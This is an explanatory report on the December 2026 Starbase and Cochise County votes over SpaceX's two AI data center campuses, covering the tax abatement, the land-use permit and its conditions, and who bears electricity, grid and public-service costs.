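# The 9 December 2026 votes on SpaceX's AI data centers in Texas and Arizona

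## The two campuses and the two bodies that will vote

On 9 December 2026, two local public bodies are due to vote on plans by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, to build two very large AI data centers. An AI data center is a campus of buildings full of specialized computers that companies use to train and run AI models. In Texas, the Starbase City Commission will consider a tax break for one campus. In Arizona, the Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission will consider a land-use permit for the other. As of 6 December, neither had voted.

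SpaceX announced the two projects together on 12 November. It plans to spend about $50 billion near Willcox, a small city in southeastern Arizona, and more than $24 billion at Starbase, the Texas city around its launch site, for a total of more than $74 billion. Occhino (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* that the company is pitching both campuses as projects that pay for themselves, and presented the two votes as a test of that pitch.

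| | Cochise County, Arizona | Starbase, Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Along U.S. Highway 191 near Willcox, about 80 miles east of Tucson | Near the Port of Brownsville, at the southern tip of the state |
| First-announced acreage | About 747 acres | About 444 acres |
| Power source | The public grid, through two electric cooperatives | A gas-fired power plant on the site |
| Promised permanent jobs | 1,000 | More than 500 |
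| Construction jobs | 5,500 forecast | More than 3,000 already created by 12 November, by SpaceX's count |

Some of these figures are uncertain or incomplete. SpaceX put the Texas investment above $24 billion in one place and at no more than $24 billion in another, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX's $74 Billion-Plus Computing Plans Face Hearings in Two States* (2026), while the city of Starbase expects about $24 billion for the initial phases alone. The $50 billion for Arizona is SpaceX's own figure, and the company gave no total in its permit application. The Arizona acreage comes from the county's public notice of 5 November, and SpaceX's plans have since grown to about 1,351 acres.

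The biggest difference between the campuses is where their electricity comes from. The Arizona campus would draw about six gigawatts (GW), or 6,000 megawatts (MW), when complete. That is nearly two-thirds of the record peak demand of Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers. The power would arrive through two electric cooperatives, which are not-for-profit utilities owned by their customers, called members. Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative sells electricity to homes and businesses in the area, and Arizona Electric Power Cooperative generates power and runs the high-voltage lines that deliver it. SpaceX plans no power plant of its own in Arizona, only backup gas generators of about 10 MW for each of up to nine buildings, which could supply a tiny part of the campus's demand.

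SpaceX has chosen to power its Starbase campus in Texas with an on-site power plant, and says the campus will not draw on the public grid at all. Electricity bills are therefore mainly a concern in Arizona, while the debate in Texas has been more about taxes, water and air quality.

### Why a rocket company builds data centers

SpaceX began operating data centers as well as rockets in February 2026, when it bought xAI, the AI developer that Musk founded. AI is now its largest business, ahead of rockets and Starlink, its satellite internet service. In the three months to 30 September, its AI segment, now called Super Intelligence, brought in $7.56 billion of the company's $14.575 billion in revenue, EconoTimes reported from its quarterly filing. That is about 52 percent of the total.

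SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, two leading AI developers, and Occhino notes that this business has become central to the company's valuation.

SpaceX spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. In August, on the company's first earnings call since going public, Musk defended the spending to investors by saying that people who can design reusable rockets will find data centers a "trivial problem". He likened the contest with competitors to the New York Yankees playing a children's team, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). Such skill might explain why SpaceX expects to build quickly, but the revenue better explains why it wants to, since a computer earns no rent until it is running. The revenue also gives SpaceX a motive to resist delay in Arizona, although the company gave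 the county a different reason for keeping the hearing date. It said that other agencies' approvals come later in any case and that waiting would only push them back.

### What each body can decide

Neither commission regulates utilities or sets electricity rates. One is a three-member city commission voting on a tax matter, and the other is a volunteer planning board voting on a land-use matter. News coverage could give the impression that they will judge electricity costs. Fortune ran Occhino's article under a headline about who pays for the power, and *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026), a Newsweek article, described votes that would determine the future of the plans.

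Starbase incorporated as a city in 2025. *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* (Greenwood, 2026) found from city records that two of the city's three commissioners work for SpaceX. The mayor, Bobby Peden, is the company's vice president for Texas test and launch, and Jordan Buss is its senior director of environmental, health and safety. The third commissioner, Lois Wallace, conducts clinical trials for a pharmaceutical company. At a 7 p.m. hearing on 9 December, the three will consider a property tax abatement and a related economic development agreement. An abatement is an agreement by a local government to forgo some or all of its property tax on a project for a set number of years. Giella reported that this one would cover all of the city's tax for ten years, though the city put neither the value nor the duration in its public notice.

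The vote falls to Starbase because it annexed the site after Brownsville removed the land from its city limits. Brownsville did so earlier in 2026 at SpaceX's request, Ardary (2026) reported in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed*. The commissioners can give up only their own city's tax, and rejecting the abatement would make the campus more expensive for SpaceX without forbidding it. If SpaceX's count of jobs is right, construction had begun well before the hearing.

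The Arizona commission has more direct power over whether a campus is built. Its members are volunteers, nine of whom attended the meeting of 11 March 2026, according to the Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission's *Draft Minutes* (2026). They will vote on a special use permit, which Cochise County calls a special use authorization, at a hearing that starts at 2 p.m. in Bisbee. Such a permit approves a land use that the zoning rules allow only after a hearing, usually with conditions. The county wrote its rules for data centers only this spring. Under the proposal that staff presented in Cochise County's *Zoning Text Amendment Public Hearing* (2026), every data center needs this authorization.

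Tombstone Resources LLC filed the application on 30 October without naming SpaceX. On 24 November SpaceX told the commission that it owns Tombstone outright and will build, own and operate the campus.

The commissioners can refuse the permit or grant it with conditions. A condition is a requirement in the permit that the county can enforce, unlike a promise in an application or an advertisement. County planning staff have recommended approval with 13 conditions, but the commission can ignore that advice, as De Leon (2026) explained in *County planners recommend approving SpaceX's Cochise data center, with 13 conditions*, in the local newsletter Tucson Daily Brief. The commission has little say over electricity. Staff wrote into the conditions that the county is not judging whether the grid can handle the load. According to De Leon (2026), in *SpaceX asks Cochise County to keep its Dec. 9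 data center hearing*, SpaceX similarly told the commissioners that they decide whether, where and on what terms it may build, and that their vote does not depend on the power supply.

Residents who ask who pays for the power are usually asking about cost shifting or stranded costs. Cost shifting means charging other customers or taxpayers for costs that one customer causes. A stranded cost is the unpaid part of an investment made for a customer who then leaves, scales back or never arrives, such as the money still owed on a new power line to a campus that SpaceX never finishes. For the Arizona grid, protection against both depends largely on the electric service agreement, which neither commission will vote on. This contract sets the price, guarantees and exit terms on which a utility supplies a large customer.

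### Who holds the other powers

Four other public bodies have decided, or will decide, much of what the two commissions cannot:

- The Arizona Corporation Commission, an elected board, regulates utility rates and contracts, and must approve the electric service agreement before the Arizona campus can receive retail power.
- The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues air permits, and has issued one for the gas plant at Starbase.
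- The Cochise County Board of Supervisors, the county's elected governing body, hears appeals against the planning commission's decision, which is otherwise final.
- The Cameron County commissioners control the county's share of the property tax on the Texas site, and have declined to pursue an abatement.

Besides hearing appeals, the Cochise supervisors would be party to a development agreement with SpaceX, a contract between a developer and a local government on matters such as roads, emergency services and who pays for them. Staff's conditions would require SpaceX to sign it before the first building permit is issued. The planning commission will not vote on the agreement, so even if it approves the permit on 9 December, much of what "paying its own way" would mean for county taxpayers will still be undecided.

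Several state and county approvals would also follow. The chairman of the supervisors, Frank Antenori, listed them at a meeting on 1 December: a state permit and traffic study for highway access, state permits for air quality, hazardous materials and water, and then county building permits. De Leon (2026) reported in *Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to tell Mayes her SpaceX data center letter* that he expected the process to take months. Supervisor Kathleen Gomez added that the project could still be stopped along the way. Both were answering critics who treat the permit as the final decision, and the list supports them, since SpaceX could not clear land the day after an approval. But each later review covers a particular subject, while the county decides the general question of whether a data center belongs on this site.

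Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accepts that division even though she wants the county to wait. Her office has no vote, but it enforces the state's environmental, air quality and nuisance laws. She told residents at a town hall that she has less power than Antenori "on the front end", according to De Leon (2026), in *At Cochise town hall, Mayes says she'll help write a bill*. She can still press for a change in the law, and has promised to help draft a statewide moratorium, a temporary halt on accepting or approving applications for new data centers.

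In Texas, the city of Starbase and Cameron County decide separately on tax breaks for SpaceX. SpaceX asked the county for a ten-year abatement and offered payments in lieu of taxes (PILOTs), which are negotiated yearly payments to a local government that replace the property tax it gives up. The commissioners voted 3-2 against taking the request to a second meeting, where they would have examined the financial terms. Joey Lopez, one of the two who voted to proceed, called the request "dead" afterward (Edwards, 2026, *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center*). The refusal does not bind Starbase, because city and county are separate taxing jurisdictions, and it does not stop SpaceX from building (Marigny, 2026, *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*). If Starbase votes yes on 9 December, SpaceX would not owe the city's tax but, as things stand, would still owe the county's.

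### Main events, September 2026 to January 2027

- 30 September: SpaceX closes a quarter in which AI brings in more than half of its revenue.
- 30 October: Tombstone Resources applies for the Cochise County permit.
- Early November: a 90-day moratorium on data centers takes effect in Brownsville, which no longer includes the SpaceX site.
- 3 November: Texans elect Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on halting data center construction, as governor.
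- 9 November: EconoTimes' *Starbase Council to Weigh Tax Relief for SpaceX’s $24 Billion First Phase* (2026) reports the date of the Starbase hearing.
- 12 November: SpaceX announces both campuses.
- 16 November: the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issues the air permit for the Starbase gas plant.
- 17 November: Cameron County commissioners vote 3-2 against advancing the county abatement.
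- 19 November: Mayes asks the Cochise commission to postpone its vote until state and federal agencies have reviewed the project.
- 24 November: SpaceX asks the commission to keep the date.
- 1 December: the Cochise supervisors vote 3-0 to send Mayes a letter rejecting her request.
- 2 December: Cochise County posts its staff's recommendation to approve the permit.
- 3 December: nearly 300 people attend Mayes's town hall near the Arizona site, by the count of Mendoza (2026), in *Cochise County residents voice opposition to proposed SpaceX data center*.
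- 9 December: the Cochise commission is due to vote in the afternoon and the Starbase commission in the evening.
- January 2027: Hinojosa takes office in Texas, and Arizona lawmakers convene, with the moratorium bill expected before them.

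## What it means for a data center to pay its own way

SpaceX has made several promises about who will bear the costs of its campuses, some firmer than others. Giella reported that the company describes the Texas campus, with its on-site power plant, as designed to "stand on its own". SpaceX also expects both projects to enlarge the local tax base and bring in money for schools and public services. It was more cautious about Arizona electric bills, offering in its announcement only to "potentially" reduce them, according to a report from The Hill that appears in Slashdot's *SpaceX To Invest $74 Billion Into Data Center Construction Projects* (2026).

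SpaceX's 24 November letter to the Cochise commission was more specific. De Leon reported that under the proposed power agreement, the company would pay for its electricity, pay in advance for the grid upgrades the campus needs, and post financial security before receiving any power. SpaceX argued that these terms would keep existing customers from subsidizing the project.

On 22 November, Fortune paraphrased SpaceX as saying that the campuses will pay their own way. Occhino asked whether the company or its neighbors would pay for power plants, water and grid upgrades. Neither commission can answer that with a yes or a no, because "pay their own way" covers several different claims.

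Arizona's utility regulators use similar words in a narrower sense. Kevin Thompson, who chairs the Arizona Corporation Commission, said in March that all growth has "to pay their own way" (Copper Courier, 2026). He meant that households and small businesses should not bear the cost of serving new customers. Another commissioner, Lea Márquez Peterson, said in a November interview that customers "are asking for proof" that growth pays for growth (Howland, 2026, *Arizona's longest-tenured utility commissioner on large loads, affordability and Western markets*). A data center could meet the regulators' standard and still cost a county money for roads and fire protection.

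### Five claims in one phrase

"Paying its own way" can mean any of the following:

- The company pays for the electricity it uses.
- The company pays for the power lines and power plants that a utility builds to serve it.
- Other people do not inherit unpaid costs if the company leaves, scales back or never arrives.
- The company covers the public services it needs, such as roads and fire protection.
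- The neighbors end up better off than they would have been without the project.

A data center can pay its own way in one of these senses but not in another. Project Baccara, a large data center project in Arizona, will at first generate its own power, so it will pay for both its electricity and its power plant. Later it will connect to Arizona Public Service's transmission system and keep its gas plant as a backup. An opinion piece in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) argued that this could shift long-term costs to other customers, although the Arizona Corporation Commission had concluded otherwise when it approved the project.

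A promise to pay for new power plants can also cover only part of the power a data center needs. According to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2025), Tucson Electric Power told the commission's vice chair that one data center would pay in full for any new generation it needs beyond an initial 286 MW. The utility will supply the first 286 MW from plants already in its 2023 plan. If the data center closed early, the utility would still have those plants, and how well other customers were protected would depend on the rest of the contract.

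A company that pays for its own power may still owe money for public services, and its data center may still affect the neighbors. At Starbase, SpaceX would supply its own electricity while asking the city to forgo its property tax for ten years. In Southaven, Mississippi, SpaceX's AI business built its own gas-fired supply, which had a capacity of about 1,775 MW by July. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had sued in April, calling it an unpermitted power plant, Scientific American reported. SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* states that the company is committed to lowering Americans' energy costs and minimizing the effect on nearby communities.

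Neighbors can also fare differently. Janie Melendez, a schoolteacher in Brownsville, said her home had tripled in value since SpaceX moved in. Occhino noted that such a rise benefits owners but tends to push up property tax bills and rents. A renter on Melendez's street could therefore be worse off.

### How a large customer changes other people's bills

A new data center can lower its neighbors' electricity bills by helping to cover the utility's fixed costs, such as debt on lines and power plants and wages for repair crews, which barely depend on how much power the utility sells. If the data center pays more than it adds to the utility's costs, other customers have less to cover. If it pays less, they make up the difference.

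A hypothetical utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs and sells one billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. It must charge 10 cents per kWh to cover those fixed costs, plus 5 cents for the power itself. A household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $150, of which $100 goes toward fixed costs and $50 toward energy.

A new data center then opens and uses another billion kWh a year, a steady demand of about 114 MW. To serve it, the utility borrows to build lines and substations, which adds $40 million a year to its fixed costs for 20 years. In every case below, the data center pays for its own power at the full 5 cents per kWh. The cases differ in how much it contributes to fixed costs.

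| Situation | Utility's fixed costs per year | Data center's contribution | Left for other customers | Household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $100 million | None | $100 million | $150 |
| It pays more than its added cost | $140 million | $60 million | $80 million | $130 |
| It pays less than its added cost | $140 million | $30 million | $110 million | $160 |
| It leaves after five years | $140 million | None | $140 million | $190 |

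The rate for other customers changes by the added fixed cost minus the data center's contribution, divided by the power those customers buy. If the data center contributes $60 million, that is $20 million more than the added cost, which spread over one billion kWh lowers the rate by 2 cents per kWh. If it contributes $30 million, the rate rises by 1 cent per kWh.

The household loses the most when the data center leaves. If the data center contributes $60 million a year for five years and then closes, the household saves $20 a month while it is open, or $1,200 in all. For the next 15 years, unless the utility finds another use for the equipment, the household pays $40 a month more than it did at the start, or $7,200. Its net loss over the 20 years is $6,000. This is a stranded cost, and it can follow from a deal that looked generous when the parties signed it.

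On 18 November, members of Sulphur Springs Valley Electric Cooperative, which would sell the Arizona campus its power, asked their board who would pay if the cooperative borrowed to build lines or substations and SpaceX then delayed, shrank or abandoned the project. One member said that without firm answers they "are signing a blank check" (Tucson Daily Brief, *SSVEC members voice opposition to SpaceX data center at co-op board meeting*, 2026).

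They also asked whether serving SpaceX would push the cooperative into buying more expensive wholesale power. The invented example leaves this out by holding the price of energy at 5 cents. Many utilities buy power on wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed to meet demand typically sets the price that every seller receives. New demand brings more expensive plants into use, which raises the price for all buyers. If the data center pushed the price from 5 cents to 7, the household would pay $20 more a month for energy and lose its entire saving, even though the data center was paying its bills in full. A utility that owns its plants or has bought power years ahead is less exposed to such increases, at least until those contracts end.

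### What research has found

From 2019 to 2024, electricity prices adjusted for inflation fell in the US states where electricity use grew fastest, and generally rose in states where it shrank. *AI for AI* (2026), a paper on power supply for data centers, summarizes this finding from a regression analysis by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research center, and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm.

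The presence of many data centers did not appear to change that pattern, according to *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a set of slides by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group. One reason, according to the slides, is that most of the recent growth in costs came from transmission and distribution, while extra power was relatively cheap, so states with rising sales could spread costs that were rising anyway over more kWh. The two organizations have since updated the research, and Brattle's *Electricity Price Trends* (2026) describes the main findings as largely the same.

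The first of two difficulties in applying this to a household's bill is how researchers measure the price. *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends* (Hledik, 2026) defines the "all-in" price as customers' total bills divided by total sales. This average can fall while households pay more. In the invented example, when the data center contributes only $30 million, it pays 8 cents per kWh in total and the household pays 16. The average across both is 12 cents, down from 15 before the data center came, but the household's bill rises by $10 a month.

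*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) avoids that problem by estimating the effect on households separately. It measures the change in the total amount residential customers pay, holding their power use fixed.

The other difficulty is that data centers may seek out places where power is already cheap. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* shows that states with relatively low prices added more data center capacity than states with large price increases. Household prices rose most steeply in California, which had little data center growth relative to its demand. Virginia had the most data center growth, but its prices rose by close to the average. These comparisons are enough to reject the idea that data centers explain most of the differences between states, but they cannot show what Virginians would have paid without data centers.

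Economists try to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity prices with an instrumental variable, an outside factor that influences where data centers go but doesn't otherwise affect prices. The Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit research organization, and Watershed, a climate software company, used this method in a working paper. They estimated that data centers modestly reduced average household rates between 2015 and 2024 by spreading fixed costs, as *AI for AI* reports. This is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of states, provided that the outside factor affects prices only through data centers. But the estimate is a national average, so customers of a particular utility could still be worse off.

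Whether the benefit will last is much less certain. *AI for AI* points out that the favorable findings come from a period when demand grew more slowly than current forecasts predict and existing power plants had spare capacity. Some forecasts show US demand growing by as much as 40 percent over the next decade, which could leave many regions short of supply. Berkeley's Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) also caution, in *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*, that the causes of price changes differ by state and over time, and that the relationships may change. The 2026 slides give recent trends in PJM, the power market that serves much of the eastern United States, as an example of why the past may be a poor guide to the future.

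A simulation of Texas gives a less favorable result. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models what would happen if the state's power system had to accommodate 371 announced data center projects with a total demand of 38.9 GW by 2030. It links models of power plant construction, the wholesale market, new transmission lines and the rules that divide costs among customers. In one representative case, the cost to households rises by 1.64 cents per kWh, or $16.40 a month for the household in the invented example. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and regulated transmission charges for the rest.

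The increase depended heavily on policy details. It fell to 0.92 cents when the researchers allowed new gas plants near the data centers, and rose to 1.87 cents when they left data centers out of the group that shares transmission costs.

In the simulation, households can pay more even where data centers pay for their own electricity and a share of the lines. This result is modeled, not observed, and it assumes that developers will build the projects they have announced, although they may never build some of them. It does not contradict the historical studies, because those cover modest growth on systems with spare capacity, while the simulation covers very fast growth on a system that has to expand.

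SpaceX's Arizona campus looks more like the Texas case. The 371 Texas projects average about 105 MW each, and the Arizona campus would draw more than fifty times that when complete. The finding that data centers have lowered bills in the past is therefore weak evidence that this one will, and the contract matters more.

### How contracts protect other customers

In the invented example, the household loses money because nothing obliges the data center to keep paying for equipment that the utility built on its behalf. Utilities and regulators have several usual ways of closing that gap:

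- A minimum bill obliges the customer to pay a set amount however little electricity it uses. A minimum contribution of $40 million a year for 20 years would cover the new equipment in the example even if the data center stood empty.
- Collateral is cash, a bank's letter of credit or a similar guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer stops paying.
- An exit fee is a charge for ending the contract early. In the example, 15 years of payments at $40 million leave $600 million to cover, or somewhat less if the utility receives the money at once and can pay off its debt.
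- A separate rate class puts very large customers under their own prices, so that regulators can assign them the costs they cause and keep those costs out of household rates.

Collateral matters most when the customer on the contract is a subsidiary. A long-term minimum bill does little to protect the utility if the subsidiary has no money, and the utility may have no claim on the parent company unless the parent has guaranteed the debt. Tombstone Resources, the applicant in Cochise County, was formed only in July, according to Tucson Daily Brief.

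A customer can also pay for the lines before the utility builds them, as SpaceX has offered to do in Arizona. The utility then has no construction debt to recover if the customer leaves. Someone must still maintain the lines or take them down, which the cooperative's members also asked about.

Arizona has begun to add some of these protections to its rules. At a workshop in April, commissioners and utilities discussed special tariffs, or price schedules, for very large customers to protect households from cost shifting, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission (2026). In August the commission approved a fast-track process for such customers. Commission staff must check, among other things, whether any other class of customers would subsidize the new customer.

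How well these terms work depends on the amounts and dates. In the example, a five-year minimum bill on equipment that takes 20 years to pay off would still have left the household paying $190 a month. None of the terms prevents a rise in wholesale prices, which reaches other customers through the market rather than through the data center's contract. Jason Bowling, the cooperative's chief executive, told members that the cooperative could rely only on protections written into "enforceable agreements", not on promises in a slide presentation. On 18 November there was no final agreement to inspect.

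### The national pledge

In March 2026, a month after SpaceX bought it, the AI company xAI joined Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle in signing the national Ratepayer Protection Pledge, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The signatories agreed to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation for their data centers and to pay for all the upgrades needed to deliver that power. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay those rates whether or not they use the electricity.

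The commitment to pay regardless of use works like a minimum bill, and would limit stranded costs if a contract made it last long enough. The commitment on generation could affect wholesale prices, since new plants can offset new demand. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, quotes the pledge as requiring supply that is "new or otherwise additive". Households might still pay more, since the Texas simulation showed an increase of 0.92 cents even with new gas plants nearby. The White House's summary of the pledge also covers local hiring and training, but not property taxes or the cost of roads and fire protection.

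In Arizona, SpaceX has told the county that the company and Arizona Electric Power Cooperative would buy wholesale power from across the western grid. Buying power from existing plants would not by itself add supply, so whether the campus would meet the pledge depends on what they buy.

The pledge is also voluntary, as TechInformed noted, and the White House lists xAI as the signatory, not SpaceX or Tombstone Resources. To collect on these commitments, the cooperative would need them in the electric service agreement, with amounts, dates and a guarantor.

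## The Cochise County permit and its thirteen conditions

SpaceX has no final power contract in Arizona, so the county's land-use permit would set the first enforceable terms for the company there. Tombstone Resources, the SpaceX subsidiary, opened the permit case, SU26-22, in October, but the commission will vote on a replacement application dated 30 November. The new version is 175 pages long and names SpaceX as the applicant, according to *Cochise County Planning and Zoning Commission* (De Leon, 2026), a preview of the hearing. Sheila McCorkle, SpaceX's vice president for Starship legal, signed the application. The county put it in the commissioners' hearing packet on 3 December, six days before the vote.

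### What SpaceX wants to build

The campus, which SpaceX calls Colossus 3, would stand beside the Apache Generating Station, an existing power plant. The campus would have up to nine single-story computing buildings of about 493,000 square feet (just over 11 acres) each, or about 102 acres for all nine. SpaceX would build them in four phases, starting in April 2027. It also plans about 24 gigawatt-hours of batteries, enough to run the full six-gigawatt campus for four hours.

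The company has asked for three exceptions to the county's usual limits:

- Height: 40 feet for the buildings and 80 feet for cooling equipment and water tanks, where the limit is 30.
- Site coverage: up to half the land, where the limit is a quarter.
- Construction hours: around the clock, seven days a week, where the rules normally allow 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. on weekdays.

The nine buildings alone would cover about 14 percent of the original 747 acres, well under the usual limit of a quarter. The request to cover half presumably also counts what surrounds them, such as cooling equipment and batteries. Staff would still limit blasting and pile driving to the daytime.

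The Cochise County supervisors adopted data center rules 3-0 in April, when the county had no active applications, CALÓ News reported. McLachlan (2026) explained to the supervisors in *Docket R-26-01 (Data Centers)* that Arizona had no siting rules for data centers and that county staff wanted standards in place before any developer applied. Many residents wanted a ban instead. The rules may have changed since April. *Exhibit A* (2026), the county's March draft, allowed construction on Saturdays as well as weekdays, and the supervisors discussed amendments in August, according to Govly's *20260825 Work Session Zoning Ordinance Text Amendments Data Centers* (2026).

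### What the commission can do, and what happens next

The commissioners can approve the application, approve it with conditions, deny it, or continue the hearing to a later date. A continuance would give Mayes at least some of the delay she requested. The area's three state legislators asked the commission to approve the project as submitted and not to make it wait for other agencies.

The later permits that Antenori listed on 1 December are a normal part of the process. When the commission approved a guest lodge in 2022, Cochise County reminded the applicant in a letter on *Docket SU-22-15 (Rooster Ridge Guest Lodging)* that the vote only authorized him to apply for further permits.

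A decision becomes final unless someone appeals to the Board of Supervisors within 15 calendar days, or by 24 December for a vote on 9 December. Under *Exhibit A* (2025), a county text revising the appeal rules, the applicant, the county's zoning inspector and anyone else "aggrieved in any manner" by the decision may appeal. The supervisors would have to hold a hearing within 60 days and decide within 90. They could affirm, reverse or modify the decision, or send it back to the commission once. An appeal filed on the last day could run until 24 March 2027, about a week before SpaceX hopes to begin construction. Under the same text, SpaceX must accept the conditions in writing within 30 days of an approval, or the permit becomes void.

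The supervisors might therefore have to judge a project they have already argued about in public. De Leon reported that on 1 December, before approving their letter to Mayes, the supervisors cut from it a sentence about the county's responsibility to weigh the project's potential economic benefits. The cut may help them if an opponent later accuses them of prejudging the project.

### How staff scored the project

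County rules list ten factors for judging a special use. In his staff report, county planning manager Matthew Taylor found that SpaceX's project meets six and partly meets two, and that the other two do not apply because the state controls the highway. De Leon reported that the partly met factors are the exceptions to county standards and the effects on neighbors, and that staff counted public input as met. The remaining SpaceX scores in the table follow by elimination.

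Two other cases help interpret them. Taylor's *SU26-04 (Winchester III Solar)* (April 2026) assesses a 200 MW solar plant west of Willcox. Cochise County's *SUA 23-01 (Sirota Guest Lodging Appeal)* (2023) concerns a request for guest lodging at a horseback riding business in Benson.

| Factor | SpaceX data center | Solar plant | Guest lodging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with adopted plans | Met | Met | Met |
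| Fit with the zoning district's purpose | Met | Met | Met |
| Development along major streets | Not applicable | Met with conditions | Not applicable |
| Traffic circulation | Not applicable | Met with conditions | Met with conditions |
| Adequate services and infrastructure | Met | Met | Met with conditions |
| Site development standards | Partly met | Met | Met |
| Public input | Met | Met | Not met |
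| Hazardous materials | Met | Met | Not applicable |
| Off-site impacts | Partly met | Met with conditions | Met with conditions |
| Water conservation | Met | Met | Met |

The public input score is the oddest. Staff counted more than 1,000 comments on the SpaceX project and called the response "overwhelmingly opposed". The county's files contain 2,672 pages of letters against the project and 216 pages in favor, although page counts are a poor measure of how many people wrote.

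The likely explanation is that the county's rules treat public input in two ways. In his solar memo, Taylor quoted a passage on whether the applicant has made "a reasonable effort" to address people's concerns. A company can meet that standard no matter how many residents still object. SpaceX sent a representative to a community meeting on 4 November and later revised its application, which staff could count as effort. In the guest lodging case, however, the county quoted a passage that treats "major public opposition" as a sign that residents disagree with the technical evaluation, and as a possible reason to recommend denial. It is hard to see how the SpaceX project could meet that standard when a small guest business failed to.

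If Taylor was scoring effort, his mark is defensible, but it barely measures what residents want. The commissioners can give residents' wishes more weight. Under Cochise County's zoning regulations, no set of factors can settle every case, one factor may outweigh others, and significant public protest may result in a denial. The commissioners could therefore accept all ten of Taylor's scores and still vote no.

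Commissioners who oppose the permit would need to explain why. In 2023 the commission rejected the guest lodging by four votes to two, with one abstention, and none of the four opponents gave a reason. Staff cited the lack of reasons when they advised the supervisors to overturn the decision, even though they had marked the public input criterion as not met.

The score for off-site impacts may give opponents a better argument. A special use may go ahead only if its potentially negative off-site impacts are shown to "have been mitigated". McLachlan (2025) restated this rule for the commission in *Docket R-25-04 (Special Use Appeal Remand)*. Yet Taylor wrote that dust and noise from the data center, especially during construction, are "incapable of being fully mitigated". Supporters can answer that mitigating a harm means reducing it, not removing it, and that the solar plant also needed conditions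 on this point. But the same staff report recommends allowing construction through the night, which would add to the noise.

### Power and water

Staff's thirteen conditions grant the three exceptions and impose requirements in return. The number of conditions is a poor guide to how strict they are, since Taylor attached fourteen to the solar plant, and one of those had thirteen parts.

Before each of the four phases, SpaceX would have to obtain letters from both electric cooperatives on how much power is available and where state approvals stand. It could not connect a phase until the cooperatives confirmed the supply. If power ran short, the campus could stop at one or two phases. Because the final check comes at connection, SpaceX could conceivably finish a building and have no power for it. The company would bear that risk, which gives it a reason to settle the supply early.

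The letters concern whether enough power exists, not what it will cost other customers. They would also come from cooperatives with a stake in the project. Both would gain a very large customer, and Arizona Electric Power Cooperative owns about 400 acres of the original site. Their engineering may still be right, but the county would not have its own independent check.

County staff have declined to judge whether the grid can handle the load, which is hard to reconcile with the county's data center rules. The March draft of those rules requires an applicant to show that utilities can serve the project "without adversely impacting existing users", and CALÓ News found the same wording in the version the supervisors adopted. The county would in effect leave the question of grid capacity to the cooperatives and state regulators.

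The water conditions would cap routine use at 15 acre-feet a year, or about 4.9 million gallons. SpaceX expects the completed campus to use 7 to 10 acre-feet a year, mostly for drinking and restrooms, because it plans to use dry cooling, which does not evaporate water. The cap is 50 percent above the company's highest estimate.

Staff would also ban using groundwater for cooling and drilling new wells anywhere in the Willcox groundwater basin to serve the data center. If the ban on wells covered only the site, SpaceX could drill just outside it. These limits matter because the county's zoning rules set no maximum on how much water a project can use.

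Construction also needs water, for dust control and the first filling of the cooling loops. SpaceX proposes to use the power plant's treated wastewater or bring water in from elsewhere. A cap on routine use might not cover this water. The March draft allows the county to require meters and regular reports, which would let the county check compliance with the 15 acre-foot cap without relying on the company's word.

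### Fire and wildlife

No fire district covers the site. SpaceX has proposed paying a district to serve it, providing its own emergency crew, or both. Staff would require a county-approved fire and emergency plan before the first building permit, and a company crew trained for electrical and battery fires before SpaceX switches on its first batteries.

A crew is required because the batteries would hold thirty times as much energy as those at the solar plant, for which Taylor required agreements with the fire departments that would respond. The SpaceX crew might not be in place until the batteries are, so the plan would have to specify who responds to an ordinary fire or a medical emergency while thousands of people are working on the site. Who pays for outside help is a matter for the development agreement.

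Staff would require wildlife surveys before any digging and consultation with the Arizona Game and Fish Department. SpaceX would also have to keep the Apache Station Wildlife Viewing Area open to the public. Staff left out two of the department's recommendations. The department wanted SpaceX to bury new power lines where possible, because sandhill cranes can fly into them, and to avoid building from October through March, when tens of thousands of cranes winter nearby. An April start would avoid the cranes for the first six months, but the project has four phases and no seasonal limit, so later construction would probably take place while they are there.

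### The development agreement

The condition most relevant to whether SpaceX covers the project's costs requires a development agreement with the supervisors before the first building permit. In an outline of that agreement, the county says the goal is a project that "pays for itself" and notes that SpaceX has said it would spend about $3.6 billion on power lines and substations, De Leon reported.

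The deadline gives the supervisors bargaining power because SpaceX wants to start building in April and would need their signatures first. But the condition requires an agreement and does not specify its terms, so a contract that recovered only a small part of the county's costs would satisfy it if the supervisors approved.

To give "pays for itself" a definite meaning, the supervisors would need to specify amounts, due dates and guarantees, and decide what SpaceX owes if it builds one phase and stops. Riley Trettel, a SpaceX representative, told the community meeting on 4 November that the project would generate $30 million to $100 million in new property tax. If the county hired staff or widened roads based on the higher figure, it could end up badly short of money. A guaranteed minimum payment would give it an amount to budget with.

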